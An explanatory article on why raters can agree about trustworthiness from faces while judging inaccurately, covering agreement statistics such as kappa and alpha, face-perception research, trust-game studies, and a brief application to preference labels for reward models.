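# Consensual inaccuracy: when raters agree because they share the same misleading cues

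## What is the difference between raters agreeing and raters being right?

Consensual inaccuracy occurs when people who judge the same things agree with one another well beyond chance, but their judgements predict little about those things. Much of the evidence comes from people judging photographs of strangers. They agree about who looks trustworthy but struggle to tell who behaves honestly. This matters when people treat agreement among raters as a sign that the ratings are good. Psychologists often do this, and AI developers do something similar when they train systems on human judgements about which of two answers is better.

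Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, photographed 46 students and then gave them a timed test, with a cash prize on offer, on which they could cheat by working past the bell. Twenty-six of them cheated. Fifty students at another university then rated each photograph for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings of any two raters correlated at .20 on average, which is modest but clearly above zero. The average rating of each face correlated at .06 with that student's behavior on the test, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With only 46 faces the estimate is rough (by the usual approximation, a true correlation anywhere from about −.23 to .34 would fit the data), but the data give no sign that the raters could tell who had cheated.

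Raters are the people who judge, and they are called annotators when their judgements become training data for an AI system. The target is the person or thing they judge, here a student in a photograph. A cue is a feature of the target that a rater can observe and use, such as a slight smile. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts the quality the raters are judging. If people with a slight smile cheat less, the smile has some validity for honesty. Cue use is how strongly the raters' judgements follow the cue, whether or not it is valid. The criterion is an independent measure of the quality, here whether the student worked past the bell.

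Agreement, or consensus, is how closely different raters' judgements of the same targets match. Accuracy is how closely judgements match the criterion. Agreement is usually much easier to measure because it requires only a second rater, while measuring accuracy requires finding out what the targets are really like.

Agreement and accuracy are related to two older terms from testing theory, reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a rating would stay the same with other raters of the same kind, and validity is whether the rating measures what people take it to measure. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but it does not establish validity. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) warns researchers who collect labels for text that annotators can agree because they all follow the same oversimplified or biased guidelines. Accuracy is better evidence of validity, though only as good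 as the criterion. For example, a student who stops at the bell in a five-minute test might still be untrustworthy with a loan.

"Consensual inaccuracy" means high agreement with low accuracy, where raters share cues that predict little. It describes one judgement of one kind of target, not the raters' ability in general. Rule and colleagues' fifty raters also judged the same 46 faces for extraversion and intelligence, with almost the same agreement (.23 and .21), but those average ratings correlated at about .3 with the students' self-descriptions and test scores. Nobody could have identified the inaccurate judgement from the agreement figures alone. For faces and trustworthiness, Slepian and Ames (2016) call the hypothesis of consensual inaccuracy the "misleading-impressions account". They contrast it with their own hypothesis that people who are treated as untrustworthy may come to behave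 that way, which would make the impressions partly true.

### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators sort 100 texts into acceptable and unacceptable, each calls 90 acceptable, and they give the same label to 82. If each had chosen the 90 at random, without reading any texts, they would also be expected to agree on 82, with 81 labeled acceptable by both (.9 × .9 × 100) and 1 labeled unacceptable by both (.1 × .1 × 100).

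Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the agreement observed and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Perfect agreement normally gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0, so the two annotators above score 0 despite their 82%. If each had instead used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 82% would have given a kappa of .64.

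For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI systems apply a user's remembered preferences in the right situations, two annotators checked 400 items and recorded, among other things, whether each preference was still valid. Both said yes every time. Agreement was 100%, but the agreement expected by chance was also 100%, so kappa was zero divided by zero, which is undefined. All 400 preferences may have been valid, but the agreement provides no evidence that both annotators would have recognised an outdated one. The annotators also judged whether each preference applied to the situation. They agreed on 99.25% of the items, with a kappa of .985, which implies that they used the labels about evenly. This result is much more informative, although the raw percentage is lower.

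### Agreement on scales

Ratings from 1 to 7 need different figures, because a 5 against a 6 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. The most transparent is the correlation between two raters. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the targets one rater scores above her own average are also the ones the other scores above his. If one rater gives three faces 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1, although the raters never gave the same face the same number. With more than two raters, researchers can correlate every pair and take the mean, which is how the .20 in the cheating study was calculated.

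The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in all the ratings that comes from differences between the targets, rather than from differences between raters or from inconsistency. The version for consistency ignores whether one rater is more generous than another, so for the three faces above it is again 1. The version for absolute agreement counts the two-point gap as disagreement and is only .33. Either version can measure the reliability of a single rater's scores or of the average over all the raters, and this choice matters a great deal in research on faces.

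Cronbach's alpha is the consistency version for average ratings. Psychologists developed it to measure how consistent the answers to a set of test questions are with one another, and face researchers apply it by treating each rater as a test question. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, interprets alpha as the expected correlation between the average ratings from one group of raters and those from a second group of the same size.

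### How modest agreement becomes an alpha of .93

The Spearman-Brown formula connects the agreement between pairs of raters to the reliability of their average. With k raters and a mean correlation of r between pairs,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If each rater's ratings are scaled to a variance of 1 and two raters correlate at r, then they share a part r of that variance, and the remaining 1 − r is specific to each rater (private taste, mood, slips of attention). Averaging over k raters leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the individual part to (1 − r)/k, because individual deviations tend to cancel out. The shared part is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the variance of the average, which rearranges into the formula above.

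For the cheating study, r is .20 and k is 50. Averaging leaves the common part at .20 and shrinks the individual part from .80 to .016, so alpha is .20/.216, or .93. Rule and colleagues reported .92. Rounding and differences in how much of the scale raters used would account for the difference. The derivation doesn't require the common part to be true, so averaging preserves a mistaken impression shared by all fifty raters just as well as a correct one.

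The formula gives these values of alpha for other cases:

| Mean correlation between two raters | 2 raters | 10 raters | 50 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .18 | .53 | .85 | .92 |
| .20 | .33 | .71 | .93 | .96 |
| .40 | .57 | .87 | .97 | .99 |

When "high agreement" is based on alpha, it may describe the average of a group whose members agree only modestly. A correlation of .20 means one rater's scores account for 4% of the variance in another's.

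Rule and colleagues' own data show the effect of the number of raters. When they asked 31 new raters how likely each of the 46 students was to cheat, the mean correlation between pairs of raters was again .20, but alpha was .88 instead of .92. In another of their studies, 50 raters judged business executives, some of them convicted of fraud. The mean correlation between pairs was only .10, but alpha was .86, and Rule and colleagues described "high levels of agreement". To their credit, they reported both figures, along with a confidence interval for the correlation (.05 to .15). That interval is good evidence that the raters' judgments had something in common, but not much.

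### The criticism of alpha in research on faces

Hönekopp argued that many attractiveness researchers had misread high alphas as evidence that people largely share the same taste. Eighty judges whose ratings correlate at .10 would produce an alpha of .90, but hardly anyone would call a correlation of .10 a shared standard. According to a review he cites, two raters' attractiveness scores typically correlate at .3 to .5, so one rater's scores account for 9% to 25% of the variance in the other's.

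He did not draw the opposite conclusion from these low numbers, because raters are also inconsistent with themselves. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at .40, and one rater's scores for the same faces on two occasions also correlate at .40. Then everything stable in the ratings is shared, and the rest is noise. To separate private taste from noise, researchers must have each rater judge the faces twice, which the standard design does not do.

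In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) collected the ratings twice, with ten raters for each of six qualities. They chose qualities on which agreement ought to differ: high for age and gender, intermediate for attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness, and low for resemblance to the rater's own mother or father. Resemblance is a clever control because the raters had different parents and so no particular reason to agree. Pairs of raters correlated at only .08 on it, but alpha was still .48. By the Spearman-Brown formula, eighty such raters would reach an alpha of about .87, which many readers would take for consensus.

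In these data, alpha separated the three groups of qualities less well than the other measures of agreement between raters. The mean correlation between pairs of raters separated them much better, especially when compared with how consistent raters were with themselves. For the gender of unfamiliar faces, raters correlated at .79 with each other and .87 with themselves, so they shared almost all of the stable part of their judgments. For dominance, the figures were .37 and .62. Kramer and colleagues recommend that researchers report such measures alongside alpha or instead of it.

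This criticism seems right to me as far as how people read alpha, but it would be a mistake to throw the statistic out.

To correlate average ratings with behaviour, researchers need averages that another group of raters would reproduce. Alpha is the right measure of that, as Kramer and colleagues accept. In the cheating study, alpha was .92, so noise in the ratings cannot explain why they did not correlate with cheating.

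A high alpha does not always hide weak agreement. *Similarities and Differences in Chinese and Caucasian Adults' Use of Facial Cues* reports alphas of .98 and .99 for trustworthiness, from 68 Chinese and 76 Caucasian raters. If every rater judged every face, working backwards from these alphas gives correlations between pairs of raters of very roughly .4 and .6, far above those in the cheating study. Readers need both the alpha and the number of raters to tell whether agreement is weak.

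People who label text for AI research usually report agreement between individual annotators, but then train on labels aggregated from several. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), by Wong and Paritosh, proposes reporting the reliability of the aggregate. James notes that single-rater figures often underestimate it. Both measures are legitimate, but neither compares the labels with a criterion for correctness.

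### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two AI answers an annotator judged better. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, until it tends to score preferred answers above rejected ones. They then adjust the AI system to produce answers with higher scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The answers are the targets here, and their length or confident tone are possible cues. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe common practice as training the reward model to predict the majority's label, while filtering out items on which annotators disagree or giving them less weight. They argue that developers should ask what the labels measure before asking how to combine them. In one of their examples, an annotator always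 takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her labels will be consistent from day to day, and if her colleagues read the word the same way they will agree with her, but the reward model will learn to score informativeness rather than helpfulness.

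## How much do people agree about faces, and what makes them agree?

Strangers agree about one another's personalities, but how much they agree depends heavily on the trait. *Consensus in Personality Judgments at Zero Acquaintance* (Albright, Kenny and Malloy, 1988) reports three studies in which 259 students rated classmates they had never met, with only appearance to go on. In the first two studies, the students agreed fairly well about who was sociable but hardly at all about who was good-natured. Differences between the classmates being rated accounted for .41 and .35 of the variance in ratings of "sociable", compared with .00 and .03 for "good-natured".

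### Splitting a rating into parts

These figures come from a round-robin design, in which every member of a group rates every other member, so that each person is both a rater and a target. Researchers can then treat a rating as a sum:

rating = group average + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect.

Suppose the average rating for sociability in a group is 4. Ann gives her classmates 5 on average, so her perceiver effect is +1. Ben receives 4.5 on average, so his target effect is +0.5. Together these predict that Ann will give Ben a 5.5. If she gives him a 7, the other 1.5 is the relationship effect, which is whatever Ann in particular sees in Ben. With only one rating it also contains noise. (The real calculation needs a small correction because nobody rates themselves.)

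Kenny (2021) defines consensus as the variance of the target effects divided by the total variance, which is the share that an intraclass correlation measures. The students could have had strong opinions and given people different scores for "good-natured", yet still had a consensus of zero because they did not agree on who was good-natured.

Much of the agreement about sociability seems to have come from attractiveness. The students agreed to some extent about who was attractive, and they tended to rate attractive classmates as more sociable. They also agreed beyond chance about conscientiousness. For both sociability and conscientiousness, the ratings students received correlated with their ratings of themselves. This is some evidence of accuracy, but self-ratings are a weak criterion here because people who are used to being treated as outgoing may describe themselves that way.

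Kenny puts typical consensus at about .20 among raters who don't know the target and about .40 among those who know the target well. He attributes all of the .20 to shared stereotypes and all of the .40 to the target's personality. As raters get to know someone, knowledge replaces the stereotypes, so agreement rises only modestly even though its source changes completely. This attribution comes from a model Kenny built to explain the pattern, so it is less secure than the two figures.

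### How much of a face rating comes from the face?

The students in 1988 could see clothes and posture as well as faces. The largest set of estimates for photographs and computer-generated faces comes from Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*. They pooled almost 700,000 ratings from 39 studies, with images ranging from mugshots to pictures of politicians. They grouped 20 of the traits into three dimensions, including "trustworthiness" (which covered traits such as friendly and warm) and "dominance" (such as strong and competent).

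| Dimension | Share due to the rater | Share due to the face | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 19.5% | 23.4% | 57.1% |
| Dominance | 21.0% | 13.1% | 65.9% |
| Youth and attractiveness | 27.9% | 16.5% | 55.6% |

Across the three dimensions, the rater accounted for an average of 22.8% of the variance in ratings and the face for 17.7%. Knowing how generous a rater is would therefore predict a rating slightly better than knowing which face the rater saw.

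A correlation between two raters is not affected by one of them giving higher ratings overall, so the comparable figure leaves out the share of variance due to such differences between raters. That figure is roughly .234/(1 − .195), or .29, for trustworthiness and about .17 for dominance. Both are roughly similar to the .20 in the cheating study.

The remaining variance, more than half of the total, mixes private taste with noise. To separate them, Hehman and colleagues had 211 new raters judge 50 faces twice. The particular combination of rater and face accounted for 32.1% of the variance for trustworthiness, 34.1% for youth and attractiveness and 39.5% for dominance. This exceeded the share due to the face on all three dimensions, though only narrowly for youth and attractiveness, where the face accounted for 31.6%. A large part of the disagreement is therefore stable, with different raters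 consistently seeing different people as trustworthy.

Agreement varies widely between traits, which the averages don't show. The face accounted for 6.2% to 70.6% of the variance, depending on the trait. Raters agreed readily about how typical a face was of its gender or race, and least about who looked creative. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* similarly found that impressions of age and gender were mostly shared, while impressions of character were mainly specific to the individual rater.

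Hehman and colleagues also asked 132 people how easy it would be to judge each trait from a face. For traits that seemed easier to judge, the face tended to account for a larger share of the variation in ratings (r = .62). People apparently have some sense of where raters agree. This could make a shared mistake more convincing, because the judgement would feel easy and others would agree with it.

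These shares depend on which faces the raters see. Raters who saw only fashion models would probably agree less about attractiveness than raters who saw a cross-section of the public, because the faces would differ less. The shares also vary with expression. When Hehman and colleagues compared computer-generated faces, the rater's share was 26.2% for neutral faces and 17.1% for mildly happy or angry ones.

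### The cues that raters share

Raters agree when they notice the same feature and interpret it in the same way. A smile is the clearest case, since people judge smiling faces to be warmer and more approachable. Even a resting face can look unfriendly if its brows naturally turn down, because it resembles an angry one. Faces with babyish features (a round shape, large eyes, high eyebrows, a small nose and chin) strike many raters as naive and warm, while attractive faces look more sociable and intelligent.

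Other cues make raters disagree. For example, people tend to trust faces that resemble their own, and since raters look different from one another, they tend to trust different faces.

Sutherland, Rhodes and colleagues (2019), in *Do facial first impressions reflect a shared social reality?*, tested whether individuals organise their impressions the way group averages suggest. Twenty-four British participants each rated 200 photographs of faces from the internet on twelve characteristics. The researchers ran a separate factor analysis for each person, a technique that finds which ratings rise and fall together. For 23 of the 24, warmth, trustworthiness, approachability and smiling formed a recognisable trustworthiness factor. Individuals' scores for the faces on this factor correlated at .79 on average with scores from an earlier group of raters. The correlation was only .40 for competence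 and dominance.

The .79 need not conflict with Hehman and colleagues' results, because it measures something different. Each score combines several ratings, which cancels some of the noise, and is compared with a group average rather than with another individual's score. The photographs also varied freely in expression, and "smiling" was one of the ratings behind the factor, so part of the agreement comes from people seeing who is smiling.

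### Overgeneralisation

Zebrowitz and Montepare (2008) argue in *Social Psychological Face Perception* that raters read these cues in the same way, even if the cues predict little about character, because some facial qualities are so useful for guiding behaviour that even a trace of them creates an impression. Babies are helpless, and an angry person may be dangerous. The response to babies carries over to adults with round faces and large eyes, and the response to anger carries over to people with low brows. They propose that responses also carry over from faces that show signs of illness or genetic conditions, and from the faces of people the rater knows.

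Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions, and his colleagues argue that a face looks trustworthy or untrustworthy largely because its features resemble a happy or an angry expression.

Overgeneralisation explains how an impression can be both common and wrong. The usual evolutionary version adds that the response is a product of natural selection. Missing a real threat can be fatal, while avoiding a harmless stranger does little harm, so a system that raises many false alarms may still be useful, as a smoke detector is. This argument holds only if some of the alarms are true. It works well for babyish features, because there are real babies to look after, but less well for supposed facial signs of dishonesty if it is almost impossible to tell from faces who is dishonest.

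Resemblance to familiar faces could also drive impressions without any inborn link to character. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* suggests that people learn social signals from the faces they know and misapply them to strangers. In modelling work it reviews, networks trained only to recognise familiar faces also encoded cues related to first impressions.

### Cultural learning

Cook, Eggleston and Over (2022), in *The cultural learning account of first impressions*, argue that people learn these associations during their lives. A child with a kind teacher may come to expect kindness from people who look like that teacher. But learning from personal experience explains private impressions better than shared ones. If appearance and character are unrelated, people will learn different associations from their experiences, and there is no reason for a whole community to make the same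 mistake.

They propose that much of the experience is second-hand. Storybooks, films, propaganda and religious art pair faces with personalities far more regularly than life does. Film villains, for example, are often bald or disfigured. Millions of children see the same pairings, so they learn the same associations, whether or not these hold for real people. Parents may reinforce them by saying what the strangers in a picture book are probably like.

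Experiments show that people can learn this way. *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions* (Over and Cook, 2026) describes one in which children aged 5 to 7 saw neutral faces flanked by other children who looked either happy or frightened. The participants later judged new faces more trustworthy if the faces resembled those shown among smiling children. This demonstrates a possible mechanism but does not show that storybooks and films produced the consensus among adults.

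### Do people in different cultures agree?

If the associations are inborn, people with very different upbringings should share them. Zebrowitz and colleagues compared American students with the Tsimane', an isolated people in the Bolivian rainforest. Both groups judged people with attractive faces to be more sociable and more intelligent or knowledgeable, whether the faces were American or Tsimane'. Other researchers found that British and Chinese raters both saw smiling faces and more feminine faces as more approachable.

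Over and Cook point to results in the same research that fit less well. The Tsimane' did not agree significantly among themselves about how sociable or respected the White American faces looked, although the students agreed strongly about sociability and dominance. Babyish features had no effect on the Tsimane' ratings of any trait, even though the researchers had chosen some American faces for their very babyish or very mature features. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers had to replace "intelligent" and "dominant" with "knowledgeable" and "respected" for the Tsimane'.

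A study of 12 societies found that people in more urban societies associated masculine faces with aggression more strongly. Urbanisation accounted for about 90% of the variation between societies. Over and Cook take this as support for cultural learning, since city dwellers see more films and illustrated books. But city dwellers also meet more strangers, and the two explanations are very hard to separate with only 12 societies.

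### Do children agree with adults?

From about age 3, American children judge who looks "nice", "strong" or "smart" much as adults do. In one study, their judgements were nearly as consistent as adults' by age 5 or 6. A later meta-analysis of ten studies, with 1,325 children, found that impressions of trustworthiness kept developing until somewhere between ages 10 and 13.

Impressions of faces can be learned even if they appear early in childhood, form quickly and automatically, and are widely shared. Some researchers think children who agree about faces at ages 3 to 5 are too young to have learned this from their culture, but Cook and colleagues point out that children start to associate glasses with intelligence at about the same age. Glasses are less than 800 years old, so evolution cannot explain the association. Adults also make it after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, and they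 struggle to suppress it when told to ignore the glasses.

Infants would be a stronger test. Seven-month-old German babies looked longer at computer-generated faces that adults consider trustworthy, and babies of 6 to 8 months in Japan did the same when the faces also looked dominant. However, adults also saw the "trustworthy" faces as happier and the "untrustworthy" ones as angrier (Eggleston and colleagues, 2022, *Preferential looking studies of trustworthiness detection confound structural and expressive cues*). The babies may have been responding to something like a smile, which requires no idea of trustworthiness.

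Cook and colleagues therefore want to treat impressions from expressions separately from impressions based on fixed features such as jaw shape, and they count a resting face that merely looks like a scowl as a case of expression. The distinction is sensible, but they concede a lot to the other side by drawing it this way, because emotion overgeneralisation means misreading a resting face as an emotional one. For that cue, the idea that people respond to an apparent expression is compatible with both accounts. The dispute is mainly about fixed features, where the Tsimane' results count against a universal response to babyish faces. On present evidence, a combination of inborn sensitivity to expressions and learned associations with fixed features seems more plausible than either source alone.

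## Are judgements of character from faces accurate?

Judgements of trustworthiness from photographs are slightly accurate at best. Researchers who pool many studies find a weak relationship between how trustworthy people look and how they behave, but several careful studies have found none. At least one of the more impressive results in favour of accuracy seems to have arisen because the study compared different kinds of photographs.

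### Laureates, executives and soldiers

In 2008, Porter and colleagues reported that raters found the faces of America's Most Wanted criminals less trustworthy than those of people who had received honours such as the Nobel Peace Prize. Rule and colleagues suspected that the raters were responding to the photographs rather than the people, since police mug shots look very different from press portraits. They collected pictures of 38 Nobel Peace Prize laureates, along with a mug shot and a press photograph of each of 38 minor celebrities with arrest records. All the laureates and celebrities were white men. One group of students rated the laureates and the mug shots from 1 to 7, and another rated the same pictures of the laureates and the press photographs.

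The laureates averaged 4.23 and the mug shots 3.13. This is a Cohen's d of 2.10 (the difference between the averages divided by the spread within the groups), and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. With press photographs of the same celebrities, the difference disappeared, as the laureates averaged 3.96 and the celebrities 4.02. The celebrities' arrests were the same in both cases, so the apparent accuracy must have come from the mug shots. The laureates also scored higher among mug shots than among press photographs (d = 0.59), although their own pictures had not changed. Pairs of raters agreed slightly more in the mug-shot group (.24 against .15), so anyone who took agreement as a sign of quality would have found the misleading result more convincing.

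Rule and colleagues then compared people from the same line of work. Fifty students rated 15 executives convicted of fraud, including Ken Lay of Enron, and 15 executives of the same rank in the same industries. The fraudsters' photographs all predated their arrests. The fraudsters averaged 3.85 and the others 3.97. Another fifty students rated 25 American soldiers convicted of war crimes and 25 Purple Heart recipients, matched for rank and race. The war criminals averaged 4.01 and the recipients 4.12. Neither difference was statistically significant.

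The comparison groups are not ideal. Rule and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other executives may have been just as dishonest without getting caught. The Purple Heart goes to soldiers wounded or killed in action, so the award is weak evidence of honesty.

Both differences were also in the right direction. Their effect sizes were d = 0.24 and 0.18, or correlations of about .12 and .09, which are too small for studies with 30 and 50 faces to detect reliably. Rule and colleagues had based their statistical power calculations on a d of 0.61, the average from four earlier studies. Their results are good evidence against effects of that size but do not rule out a much smaller one.

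### The students who cheated

The cheating study avoids most of these problems, because Rule and colleagues took the photographs themselves and watched the behaviour. The 46 students believed they were there to pose for a study of emotional faces. Each posed happy, angry and neutral expressions under the same lighting, and the researchers kept only the neutral pictures. After about 40 minutes of computer tasks and questionnaires, the students had five minutes to answer as many questions as they could from an American graduate admissions test, with $100 for the best result. The experimenter set a timer, left the room and watched through a one-way mirror hidden by blinds for anyone who kept working after the bell.

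This table compares agreement and accuracy for the three qualities that the raters judged:

| Judgement | Alpha | Criterion | Correlation with criterion | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | .92 | Whether the student cheated | .06 | −.23 to .34 |
| Intelligence | .93 | Score on the test questions | .28 | −.01 to .53 |
| Extraversion | .94 | Student's self-rating | .30 | .01 to .55 |

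(The intervals are approximations from the size of each correlation and the number of faces.)

Rule and colleagues concluded that the raters could read something from these faces, but not trustworthiness. Trustworthiness ratings also did not correlate with how long students cheated (.02), and raters who directly judged how likely each student was to cheat did no better.

The differences between the three traits are less certain than they look. If we treat the correlations as independent, the gap between .06 and .28 has a 95% interval of very roughly −.2 to .6. The raters may have been equally accurate about trustworthiness and intelligence, with the difference due to which 46 students happened to take part.

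Rule and colleagues also calculated a separate correlation for each rater. For trustworthiness these averaged .00, with an interval of −.04 to .04. This interval is much narrower, but it reflects differences between raters who all saw the same 46 students. It is good evidence that another fifty raters would also fail to pick out the cheaters among them, but much weaker evidence that raters would fail with other students. Settling that would require photographs of more students.

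To test whether people detect dishonesty unconsciously, Rule and colleagues showed the 46 faces to 14 women in a brain scanner and measured activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional responses. The amygdala responded more strongly to faces that the earlier raters had found very trustworthy or very untrustworthy than to faces in the middle, but its response did not differ between cheaters and non-cheaters. With only 14 participants, the scans could easily have missed a weak difference between the two groups, although they did detect the response to the raters' shared impression of trustworthiness.

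### How large is the effect across studies?

In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) found modest accuracy in two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The face-level analysis tested whether people who look more trustworthy also behave more trustworthily, and the correlation was .14. The perceiver-level analysis tested whether raters do better than chance, and the result was .27.

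A perceiver-level effect usually expresses how far raters are above chance relative to how much they differ from one another, so the larger figure doesn't mean that one rater is more accurate than the less noisy average of a group. If nearly all raters are slightly better than chance, the effect can be large even though each rater's judgements are nearly useless. In the cheating study, for example, individual raters' judgements of intelligence correlated with the test scores at only about .09 on average. The standard deviation between raters was .13, so converting their advantage over chance to a correlation in the usual way gives about .57.

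The face-level figure is more useful for deciding whom to trust. A correlation of .14 means that appearance accounts for about 2% of the variation in trustworthiness. If you picked the more trustworthy-looking of two strangers, you would be right about 54% or 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, assuming that appearance and trustworthiness both follow a bell curve. Foo and colleagues conclude that such accuracy is unlikely to be useful in practice.

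At the perceiver level, Foo and colleagues found stronger accuracy effects for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty, criminality, agreeableness and repaying money. The last four include several of the qualities people usually mean when they call someone trustworthy.

The cheating study is consistent with a correlation of .14, which is well within its interval. A study with 46 faces has only about a 15% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and researchers need around 400 faces for an 80% chance. Rule and colleagues combined their last three behavioural studies into an average effect of .03, with an interval of −.02 to .07. This interval seems to exclude .14, but it is probably too narrow because they calculated it from the spread of only four averages, two of which used the same 46 faces.

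The correlation of .14 may be too low, because one act is a poor measure of character. If a single act correlates at only .4 with a person's general honesty, a correlation of .14 between faces and the act could reflect a correlation of .35 between faces and honesty. But .14 would be too high if some of the studies in the meta-analysis compared mug shots with portraits. Foo and colleagues themselves warn that most of the studies are Western and that many are not clearly reported.

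### Can a small amount of accuracy be useful?

Siddique et al. argue that quick impressions may be useful if they are even slightly accurate, because they save mental effort. Their usefulness also depends on what information people would otherwise have used. *Social Attributions from Faces* (Todorov, Olivola and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that faces distract people from better information. In one experiment, participants guessed from photographs whether American politicians were Republicans or Democrats. Some knew that 90% of the politicians they would see belonged to one party. They could have been right 90% of the time by always naming that party, but they did far worse.

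People can also appear to read character when they are really using obvious features such as age. In another study in the review, participants identified the Republican in a pair of rival candidates 56% of the time. Republican candidates were more often white, male and older. When both candidates had the same gender and ethnicity and were less than 25 years apart, accuracy fell to 50.7%. Simple rules that used only gender, ethnicity and age did much better than the participants.

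Todorov and colleagues report that when people judged politicians, generals, chief executives and sports coaches from their faces, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (2025) links a preference for intuitive thinking with confidence in such impressions. So the people most inclined to rely on faces may be those who trust their intuition rather than those who judge faces well.

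### The kernel of truth and the trust game

The most optimistic claim about faces and trust comes from an economic experiment called the trust game. One player, the sender, decides whether to give money to another, the receiver. The experimenter multiplies this money, and the receiver decides how much to return. Both can gain if the receiver is trustworthy, but the sender loses if the receiver keeps everything.

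Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz reported five studies using this game in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection* (2012; published as a journal article in 2013). Participants sent money more often to receivers who had repaid trust. They did this without effort, and more intelligent participants were no better at it. Participants were less accurate when the pictures included hair and clothing, apparently because these details encouraged conscious judgement. Bonnefon and colleagues called the ability "genuine and effortless" and described it as modular, meaning that it works automatically and is closed to conscious reasoning.

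If they are right, the cheating study may have tested the wrong thing, because its raters gave conscious ratings with no money at stake, while the ability is supposed to appear when people decide whom to trust.

The claimed ability has always been small. De Neys, Hopfensitz and Bonnefon (2015) write that adults can tell cooperators from abusers "at least to some extent". *Age-related neural correlates of facial trustworthiness detection during economic interaction* (Salvia, Mevel and colleagues, 2020), which Bonnefon and Hopfensitz co-authored, calls the ability "minimal". Accuracy in the studies is about 55%. A correlation of .14 would give almost exactly the same accuracy in a choice between two people, although the tasks are not quite the same. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a very small effect exists.

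Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, point out two weaknesses in this evidence. Several of the studies used the same set of photographs, so they do not independently confirm one another. Some also chose the photographs that earlier participants had judged most accurately, which would make people seem easier to read than they are. The conditions under which judgements were accurate also varied between studies. Bonnefon and colleagues found more accuracy for women's faces, and only when hair and other non-facial features were removed, while another team found accuracy for men's faces but not women's, in pictures that included hair.

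Jaeger and colleagues therefore ran the game in Zurich with new photographs. Both players started each round with 12 Swiss francs. The sender could keep everything or send 10 francs, which became 30, and the receiver could return any amount. The 31 receivers had decided in advance, over five anonymous rounds, what they would return if a sender trusted them. On average they returned only 6.78 francs, and nine never returned anything.

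The senders used the faces to decide whether to send money. Among the 56 who saw the original photographs, the odds of sending money rose by 74% for each standard deviation increase in how trustworthy participants, on average, thought the receiver looked. Another 75 senders saw faces that the researchers had subtly altered with software. Their odds of sending money were 2.7 times as high for the trustworthy-looking version of a face as for the untrustworthy-looking one, even though the receivers' behaviour was the same.

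But the faces did not help. The odds of sending money rose by only 5% for each standard deviation increase in how much receivers returned, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 23% rise. Senders earned an average of 257 francs over the 31 rounds. They would have averaged 260 by choosing at random and 310 by never sending anything, though they could not have known in advance that trusting receivers would lose them money in this group.

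Some senders may have given money out of politeness rather than because they expected to get it back. Jaeger and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which they paid 266 new participants for accurate guesses of how much each receiver returned. The guesses did not correlate with the amounts returned, whether participants saw cropped photographs or the originals.

The one positive result came from the first study, where receivers who returned more got slightly higher explicit ratings of trustworthiness (coefficient .078, interval .028 to .136). The estimate was similar for participants who saw the same cropped photographs in the second study, but the interval was much wider (.066, interval −.155 to .294). The wider interval is probably more realistic, because the second study's analysis also allowed for chance differences between the receivers. If the result is real, it fits poorly with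 the modular account, because it appeared in conscious ratings and not in decisions.

Jaeger and colleagues describe their evidence against accuracy as very strong. They base this on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For the senders' decisions, the factor was 34.5 in favour of no relationship. They approximated it as

Bayes factor for no relationship ≈ exp((BIC₁ − BIC₀) / 2),

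where BIC is a score that penalises a statistical model for poor fit and for complexity. BIC₁ belongs to the model that includes the receivers' actual trustworthiness, and BIC₀ to the model without it. Each extra predictor raises the score by ln n, where n is the number of observations. A predictor that does nothing for the fit therefore gives a factor of √n. With 1,736 decisions, √n is about 42, so 34.5 is close to the maximum. But the 1,736 decisions concerned only 31 receivers, and actual trustworthiness varies only from one receiver to another. If n were 31, the maximum would be 5.6.

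This is good evidence that faces gave no large advantage, but it can't rule out a correlation of .14. Other researchers' summaries differ mainly in emphasis. Sutherland and Young (2022) describe "at best only limited accuracy", and Over and Cook call first impressions "rarely accurate".

### Photographs of the same person

A single photograph is a poor sample of how someone looks. Todorov and colleagues describe an experiment in which British participants rated the attractiveness of 20 Dutch celebrities they did not know, using 20 photographs of each. Ratings varied about as much between pictures of the same person as between different people. For any two celebrities, the researchers could choose pictures that reversed which one looked more attractive.

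Todorov and Porter found the same for seven social judgements, using photographs of people who had received no instructions about their expressions. The person who looked least extraverted on average looked more extraverted in some photographs than the most extraverted-looking person did in others. Much of this variation came from smiling. *CCD's Developing cognitive models of facial first impressions*, a summary of research at an Australian centre, reports that expression affected impressions as much as the person's identity did.

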